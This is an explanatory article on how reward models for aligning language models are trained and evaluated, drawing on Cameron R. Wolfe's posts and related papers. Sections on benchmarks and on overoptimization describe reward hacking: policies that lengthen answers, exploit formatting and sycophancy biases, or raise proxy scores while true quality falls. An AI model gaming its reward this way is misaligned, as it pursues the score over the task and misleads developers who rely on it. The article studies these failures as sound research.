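# Cameron R. Wolfe on Reward Models for Aligning Language Models

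## What is a reward model, and how does Wolfe explain its training?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how much a person would like the response. Developers use it to train chat assistants by trial and error, which requires a score for every attempt. People cannot grade every attempt in a long training run, so annotators judge a sample, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Its scores are then used in place of theirs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT.

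Cameron R. Wolfe, a research scientist at Netflix with a doctorate in deep learning, has explained this procedure several times in the newsletter Deep (Learning) Focus, which has over 51,000 subscribers by Wolfe's count. The earliest of these posts, *The Story of RLHF*, is undated, but it cites papers up to October 2023 and comes from Wolfe's time as Director of AI at Rebuy. *Using LLMs for Evaluation* followed on 22 July 2024, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* on 28 July 2025 and *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* on 16 February 2026. A long overview of reinforcement learning for language models came out later in 2026, and Wolfe describes most of it as a synthesis of earlier posts and other people's resources. The DPO post also links to a separate overview of reward models. All these posts mainly explain other people's papers, but they also include Wolfe's own opinions.

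### Why comparisons

Developers usually teach a language model a task through supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and training raises the probability that the model gives to those exact words. Wolfe objects that this training objective measures likeness to human-written text, whereas developers want good text. Wolfe quotes and adopts this argument from a 2020 paper on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues. For example, suppose a reference summary says that a man "quit his job". The training objective at the word "quit" depends only on how much probability the model gives to that word. It penalises probability given to "left" exactly as much as probability given to "lost", although "left" preserves the meaning and "lost" changes it.

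Older automatic scores had a similar weakness. ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the model's summary, so a good summary in different words scores badly. Some researchers had used ROUGE as the reward in training, which Wolfe notes can produce summaries that people rate poorly. Two papers from 2019 replaced it with a learned scorer. Böhm and colleagues trained theirs on human ratings of summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues used human comparisons between outputs.

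Comparing responses is also easier than writing them, so annotators work faster and, in Wolfe's view, more accurately. Because a model writes the responses, annotators can pick out answers better than any they could have written. Wolfe supports this with a passage from the paper on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. The argument depends on annotators recognising the better answer, which Wolfe says they can usually do. That assumption seems safer for a summary of a Reddit post than for a long proof.

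### The three steps of RLHF

Annotators first compare language models' responses to the same prompts. Developers then train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, meaning the language model in training, so that its responses score higher. In Wolfe's account, the policy generates a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), the reward model scores the finished text, and that score is the single reward for the whole sequence. The early papers used an algorithm called PPO and subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, a term that grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of a reference model.

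Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop as RLHF, but the reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests. Wolfe treats RLHF and RLVR as the two broad categories in use today. RLVR needs tasks with checkable answers, whereas developers can collect preferences for any task, so they typically use RLHF for open-ended work.

### Who compares what

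The basic unit of training data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Wolfe describes three ways of collecting these pairs. Stiennon and colleagues showed annotators two summaries at a time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired 40 annotators who had passed a screening test and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so annotators produce far more data for each prompt they read. For Llama 2, Meta returned to showing two responses, but asked annotators how much better the preferred one was and had them judge one criterion at a time, such as harmlessness. Meta used more than a million comparisons. By 2025, Wolfe's definition of preference data also includes pairs marked by an LLM judge, which is a language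 model prompted to compare responses.

Wolfe emphasizes close contact between annotators and researchers through thorough onboarding, a shared channel for questions, and ongoing checks of how often the two groups agree. Both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues recommend this. It helps the data reflect the researchers' criteria, which the reward model can learn only from that data. Although Wolfe does not say so, this gives "human preference" a fairly narrow meaning. The reward model learns the choices of a trained group following a company's instructions, which may differ from the choices the public would make. High agreement with the researchers brings the model closer to their own judgement.

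Developers usually collect preference data more than once. Llama 2 went through five rounds of RLHF, and Anthropic, in work from 2022, retrained its assistant about weekly as new comparisons came in. Wolfe presents the rounds mainly as a practical arrangement, since data arrives over time. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a stronger reason, which is that developers need preferences on text from the model they are training. Each round of training changes how the policy writes, so a reward model trained only on the old policy's responses must score text unlike its training data. Collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses reduces this mismatch.

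### From language model to scorer

A reward model is a language model with a different final layer. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a vector of numbers, and its final layer, the "head", converts that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace this head with one that outputs a single score. Wolfe calls the new layer a regression head, and the DPO post calls the same layer a linear classification head. In the usual design, as Lambert explains, the score comes from the position of the end-of-sequence token, where the model has processed the whole response.

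The rest of the network normally starts from the weights of the pretrained or fine-tuned language model. Wolfe writes that this gives the reward model the same knowledge as the model it will score. The two models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a reward model of the larger size was sometimes unstable.

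### The Bradley-Terry loss

The annotators supply choices and the network outputs scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Wolfe uses the most popular one, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each response a strength of e^r, where r is its score. The exponential keeps the strength positive however low the score falls. The probability that people prefer response A to response B is then A's share of the combined strength:

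P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where the sigmoid is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum, and each pair adds the following loss, which training drives down:

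loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives one response a score of 2 and another a score of 1.

| Case | Chosen score | Rejected score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human preferred the higher-scored response | 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| The human preferred the other response | 1 | 2 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| Preference as in the first case, 5 added to both scores | 7 | 6 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
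| Preference as in the first case, both scores doubled | 4 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |

Training adjusts the scores more when the model gave the recorded choice a lower probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 minus that probability, so its magnitude is 0.269 for the pair in the first row and 0.731 for the pair in the second. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore have the most influence on training. The size of the gap between two scores also has a meaning. If three in four annotators prefer A to B, the loss on that pair is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log 3, about 1.1.

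Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing because only their difference enters the formula. The added amount can vary between prompts, as long as both responses to the same prompt receive it. Wolfe works through a proof from the paper that introduced DPO, by Rafailov and colleagues (2023), which shows that two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the RLHF objective. A single score therefore means little by itself. The loss doesn't justify concluding that a response scored 4 on one prompt is better than a response scored 3 on another. Reinforcement learning nonetheless uses the raw score, so, Wolfe notes, developers usually normalise the scores after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs to average 0 over the training data.

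For Llama 2, annotators graded how much better one response was than the other, so Meta added a margin m to the loss, making it −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m). The margin is larger for larger differences in quality. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.693, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

The same loss turns up where one might not expect a reward model at all. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate scorer and no reinforcement learning, and many practitioners conclude that it does away with reward modelling. Wolfe calls this a misconception. The derivation starts from the best possible policy under the RLHF objective and solves for the reward:

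r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, as the 5 did in the table. The remaining terms go into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the policy serves as its own reward model. Wolfe concludes that DPO is reward modelling "at its core", a phrase from the RLHF Book. The post also cites studies in which policies trained with DPO did worse than policies trained with PPO on fresh samples, even though the two methods have the same objective on paper.

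### The founding experiment

Wolfe credits two papers with first applying RLHF to large language models. The earlier is the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues. They started with over three million Reddit posts, with summaries written by the posters, and filtered them down to about 120,000 good examples. They then fine-tuned pretrained GPT-3-style models, with 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters, on the human summaries to create a supervised baseline.

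In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", annotators chose the better of two summaries of the same post. The summaries came from sources including the current policy, the initial policy, other baseline models and human-written references. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then optimised the policy against it using PPO with a KL penalty. They limited summaries to 48 tokens because length affects how people rate them.

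The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a supervised model ten times its size, and the 6.7-billion model did better still. People also preferred its summaries to the human-written ones. The models also worked well on news articles, which they had not seen in training. But Wolfe notes that when annotators rated separate qualities, the largest gain was in coverage, or how much of the post's information the summary included. Accuracy, where readers are most likely to miss errors, improved only slightly over the supervised baseline, as did coherence.

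Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to general instructions, using about 13,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Annotators preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

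### Can one score put all responses in order?

Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Human preferences can violate this rule. Suppose response A is the most accurate, followed by B and then C. The order is B, C, A for completeness and C, A, B for tone. An annotator who picks whichever response wins on more of these criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If annotators make each of these choices 70% of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the reward model predicts a 50% chance for either response in each comparison.

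The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* makes this objection as part of a broader one. In utility theory, one number can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences meet certain consistency conditions, and the lecture argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences change during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the material is complex, and have many dimensions "squashed into one number". Wolfe mentions an alternative to Bradley-Terry, the Plackett-Luce model, which handles whole rankings, but it also gives each response one number, so the same objection applies.

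The circular case is a constructed example, so it doesn't show how often real annotators' preferences are circular. But every preference pair reduces several qualities to one label, which records that someone chose the first response but not whether they chose it for its accuracy or its manner. In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe treated this as a problem of conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which developers typically handled by training a separate reward model for each. By February 2026, Wolfe counts it among the main drawbacks of the method. With a single label, developers can't specify what quality consists of, and training a separate reward model for every criterion requires collecting more data and maintaining more models. Wolfe's preferred remedy is a rubric, an explicit list of criteria for an LLM judge to apply.

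Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, raise a different doubt about applying Bradley-Terry to preference data. Statisticians developed the model for contests such as chess, where each player meets many opponents who have also played one another, and everyone's rating is estimated from all the results together. A response in a preference dataset may appear in only one comparison, in which case its score depends on the network's ability to generalise from similar text. Sun and colleagues supply part of the missing justification by proving how fast Bradley-Terry reward models built on deep networks converge as the amount of data grows.

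*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) names two main approaches to training reward models: Bradley-Terry on binary preferences, and regression on scores for several attributes. In regression, annotators rate each response on its own for attributes such as helpfulness, and the network learns to predict the ratings. Unlike with Bradley-Terry, adding 5 to every prediction would ruin the fit, because the ratings determine the level of the scores as well as the differences between them. Separate ratings also distinguish some of the qualities that a preference label combines.

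For a long time nobody could say which approach worked better, because each needs data in its own format and no public dataset had both formats for the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, added preference labels and annotators' written justifications to HelpSteer2, a dataset that already had ratings, and then ran the first head-to-head comparison on matched data. It also proposed a way of combining the two methods, which suggests that each had something to add to the other. The paper compares training methods, so it leaves the objection about a single order mostly unanswered. A regression model can predict five separate ratings, but someone must still decide how to weight them to produce the single number that reinforcement learning uses as its reward.

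## How can one tell whether a reward model is any good?

The most direct test is to train a policy against the reward model and ask people whether the policy has improved. But each trial takes a full training run and a new round of human judgements, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases.

Wolfe's advice on benchmarks comes from two March 2026 posts about evaluating language models in general. In *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, Wolfe recommends sorting questions by domain, having people check the data, keeping questions close to real use and replacing them as models improve. Wolfe also calls benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" for the capabilities developers care about. The post doesn't discuss reward models, for which the proxy is less direct because a benchmark tests the reward model, while developers care about the policy. In *Applying Statistics to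 LLM Evaluations*, Wolfe objects that statistics get little attention in most evaluations and recommends publishing a standard error and a 95% confidence interval with every score.

### Pairwise accuracy

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy. Developers keep some preference pairs out of training, have the reward model score both responses in each pair, and count how often the chosen response scores higher. Random scores would give 50%. Unlike the training loss, accuracy does not depend on how large the gap between the two scores is. A reward model that scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1.9 gets the same credit as one that scores them 2 and −5.

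What counts as good accuracy depends on where the labels come from. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The best reward model agreed with the voters 66.6% of the time, and the best panel of LLM judges 68.6%. Voters have different tastes, so 100% is not realistic on such data. Other researchers avoid this problem by building pairs of responses in which one has a fault that anyone can check.

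### RewardBench and its saturation

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) took this second approach and was the first general benchmark of reward models. Each of its 2,985 examples has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and people verified the labels. The Chat category covers ordinary requests, and Chat Hard includes adversarial examples. Safety has some prompts that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. Reasoning includes pairs of correct and buggy programs. The overall score is the average of the four category accuracies.

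The researchers tested over 80 models. Small reward models scored 100% on some subsets, but on others the best models scored about 75% and many did little better than chance. The top overall score soon reached 90%, according to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 retrospective by Lambert. A table in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists eleven models, eight of which score above 90. Their Chat Hard scores still range from 76.1 to 89.7, but the average leaves little room for improvement. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), RewardBench is close to saturation and favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. Wolfe describes the same pattern with BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks on which models passed the average human score within a year. Its maintainers and other researchers responded with harder versions.

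### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did the same for reward models in *RewardBench 2*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that real users had asked chatbots. Earlier benchmarks mostly took their prompts from existing tests of language models, which makes it hard to know whether a reward model's score predicts a policy's results on those tests or the two merely share questions. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty widely used tests to rule out overlap.

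| Category | Prompts | What makes a response correct | How the researchers set the labels | Best score in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two LLM judges had to agree | 82.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule | 55.3 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of every item | 81.1 |
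| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a model should not fulfil | An LLM judge applied rubrics | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question actually put | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt | 97.6 |
| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several valid answers | Manual check | 88.3 |

In every category except Ties, the reward model scores four responses, of which one is correct, and gets credit only if the correct one scores highest. Random scoring succeeds 25% of the time. Wolfe describes a similar change in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test that raised the number of answer options from four to ten to reduce the effect of guessing.

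The four-way choice is also harder for a good reward model. Suppose a model scores the correct response above an incorrect one in 90% of comparisons. In the four-way choice, it must score the correct response above all three incorrect ones. If the three comparisons were independent, it would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. But they all involve the same correct response, so if its score is too low, the model may get several comparisons wrong together. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the true success rate can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Similarly, random scores succeed 25% of the time, whereas independence would imply 12.5%.

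The Ties category tests whether a reward model strongly prefers some correct answers over others, which accuracy does not measure. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model has no good reason to favour one of them strongly. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 6, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. The order is right, but a policy would gain four points by switching from "green" to "red" and only one by switching from "brown" to "green". Training would then push the policy more towards always answering "red" than towards avoiding incorrect answers.

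Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 93.1 to 73.1. The change from pairwise comparisons to four-way choices can't explain the whole drop. A model that gets 93.1% of pairwise comparisons right must get at least 79.3% of four-way choices right, even if no two of its errors fall on the same prompt. The new prompts and responses must therefore also be harder for it. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had also tuned their models to the first benchmark, because scores on the two versions agree less closely for other developers' models than for the models they trained themselves.

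### The current leaders

When the benchmark was released, the top score was 77.2, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as an LLM judge. *Skill-RM*, published in June 2026, reports a top score of 85.0 for a system of the same name, in which a language model judges responses against explicit criteria. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores 84.1. The Skywork model scores higher than Skill-RM on RM-Bench (92.8 to 91.5), which varies the style of correct and incorrect responses to test whether style affects the scores, but lower on JudgeBench (80.0 to 82.1), which concentrates on factual and logical correctness.

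Wolfe's statistical advice is useful for interpreting RewardBench 2 scores. The overall score weights the benchmark's six categories equally, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 in Focus, and the small categories contribute most of the noise. For a model near the top of the 2025 table, the standard error is roughly 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 2.2 points either way. The top five models in that table were within 1.1 points of each other, and the two leaders in *Skill-RM* are 0.9 apart. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evals* recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the variation in difficulty and can distinguish models whose scores are closer.

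Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, splits each four-way item of RewardBench 2 into three pairwise comparisons, so random guessing again scores 50%. Developers also tend to use several benchmarks. The tests in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) include RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and Frick and colleagues' benchmark.

### Does a higher score give better results?

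The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. On seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills, each reward model chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with only supervised fine-tuning. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result was 0.87, so the benchmark accounts for about three quarters of the variation. Factuality was the most predictive category. However, the 113 models ranged from weak to strong, so the correlation is less useful for choosing among the best few.

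The results were different for reinforcement learning. The same team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. These had been trained from a different model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with a top reward model's recipe instead of downloading the reward model itself. Their figures come from the best checkpoint of each run,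 so they don't show whether a policy got worse later in training.

Frick and colleagues tested nine popular reward models by having people vote on language models trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored these responses. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and another picked at random from its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers then trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO, one on each set of pairs, so that the copies differed only in the reward model used. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the copies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in September 2024.

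The best policy reached an Elo rating of 1216, against 1178 for the untrained Llama model, so it would win about 55% of comparisons between them. Four of the nine policies finished slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. RewardBench scores would have been a poor predictor of which four. The table compares the Elo ratings with the RewardBench scores that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* lists for the five reward models that appear in both papers.

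| Reward model | RewardBench score | Elo rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1172 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 1200 |

The reward model with the lowest score produced the best policy of the five. Frick and colleagues likewise found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Elo ratings among top models. These results suggest that RewardBench scores no longer distinguished between good reward models. They don't prove that a higher score does harm, because there were so few models and their scores were within four points of each other.

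Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines 16,038 human votes with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Elo ratings best, and the paper puts the overall correlation at 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots in the right order had almost no predictive value. That ranking averages over many comparisons, so errors on single pairs can cancel out, whereas training uses the pairs one at a time. Scoring each reward model on its weakest categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain.

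Nine policies are too few to estimate these numbers precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also picked the best predictors after comparing many. And they used DPO on a fixed set of responses, which gives the policy less opportunity than PPO does to find text that the reward model overrates.

### Why accuracy misses so much

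Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts every wrong ordering equally. Misjudging two responses the policy would almost never write does little harm, but overrating a habit the policy already has can affect the whole training run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless to this kind of training and a few help. Measures that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

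The gaps between scores matter too. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses affects the outcome of RLHF. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, even when their order is perfect.

A reward model can also pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. The accuracy of their verdicts correlated only weakly with the performance of the policies trained with them, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.95 when the score also accounted for the soundness of the rationale. Accuracy alone could barely distinguish the models on that benchmark, since they all scored between 73% and 76%.

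Predicting results is harder still when the reward model must match one person's taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this, and its ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. The two older datasets in the comparison did worse.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers report on choosing a reward model for their own training. RewardBench scores generally tracked the quality of reward models, but a higher score did not always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy's accuracy on a competition mathematics test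 was about 3% higher.

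## Why do reward models fail when a policy is trained against them?

The longer answers that NVIDIA's policy learned to write are an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated instead of doing the task better. A benchmark tests a reward model on preselected responses, whereas reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text unlike anything the annotators judged. A flaw that inflates the score of one response in a thousand barely changes a benchmark result, but once the policy produces such a response, training makes it more likely to produce another.

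### Wolfe's three weaknesses

In the February 2026 post on rubrics, Wolfe lists three drawbacks of training with reward models. Developers must collect a lot of preference data, and they lose detailed control over individual criteria. The reward model can also overfit to artifacts such as length and formatting, which adds to the risk of reward hacking.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested how well reward models represent separate qualities. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier to predict, from the vector the model uses to compute its score, whether a response was, for example, helpful or harmful. With two of the reward models, the classifier scored almost the same on helpfulness (71.1% and 71.7%), but on harmlessness it scored 90.9% with the first and 54.5% with the second, little better than chance. The two models differ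 in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. But a developer who saw only an overall accuracy score could easily miss the gap on harmlessness.

Artifacts affect good reward models too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. They found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to answer order.

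### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization means training against an imperfect reward past the point where true quality starts to fall. Finding that point with human judges would take many comparisons at many stages of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the humans. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

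They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here in units called nats. Their formulas use its square root, d. With a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gold score relative to the starting policy was

best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

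Take the best-of-N formula with a = 1 and b = 0.1:

| Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The gold score peaks at d = 5, returns to its starting value at d = 10, and falls below that value afterward. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer watching only the proxy would have seen steady improvement.

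The values of a and b here are chosen for easy arithmetic. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score falls more slowly after its peak, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice for best-of-N.

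This also explains why long runs are risky. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Doubling the length of a run would move the policy about twice as far along the curve.

With a larger reward model, the gold score peaked higher and after more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, a stayed about the same while b shrank as the reward model grew. If a is 1, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started with a higher gold score, and its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

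More data helped too, which supports Wolfe's first complaint. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. A response that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be 2 points above average in quality. The policy improves half as much as the proxy score indicates, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

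Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data. In their example, the longer answer is always the better one in the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Wolfe's third weakness is therefore closely connected to the first, since comparisons of overlong answers would teach the reward model when longer answers stop being better.

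The formula for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of what developers gain by collecting preferences in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2. Suppose they split a run of distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k, and adding up the gains gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The last term is the benefit of retraining. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested.

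Their design also leaves out annotator error. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas human annotators sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. A policy trained on human preferences can exploit these mistakes as well as the reward model's.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The same curve appears in methods with no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse. These findings are consistent with Wolfe's view that DPO is still reward modelling.

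Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with each proxy rose with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the peak only 88% as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

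Their theory treats optimisation as picking a winner from a limited field. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the data can't help a policy do better than choosing the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n responses is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The amount of KL divergence allowed, K, sets a second limit of σ√(2K). The lower limit applies, so

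gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Developers should therefore let K grow roughly with log M. Ten times as much preference data would justify about 2.3 more nats of drift, which is not much for the money.

For the smallest proxy, a logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation, almost as much as the square root of a logarithm, which explained 99.2%. Growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57.1%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that returns diminish sharply, but the exact formula is less certain. Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula only with best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of existing responses, without training a policy or using human preferences.

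### What the KL penalty can do

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. In *REINFORCE*, Wolfe says the aim is to increase reward without making the new model significantly different from the reference model, which is usually the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began. Computing the exact KL divergence requires comparing probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so developers usually estimate it from the tokens in the response, as Wolfe explains in the 2026 overview. The simplest estimate takes the log of each token's probability under the policy, subtracts the log of its probability under the reference model, and sums the results. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the difference is 0.69. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the value in Wolfe's sample code, that token reduces the reward by 0.069.

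Wolfe distinguishes this penalty from PPO's clipping, which discourages large changes within one batch of updates but still allows many small changes to add up. The KL penalty discourages total drift from a fixed starting point, which helps keep the policy near text that the reward model can score sensibly.

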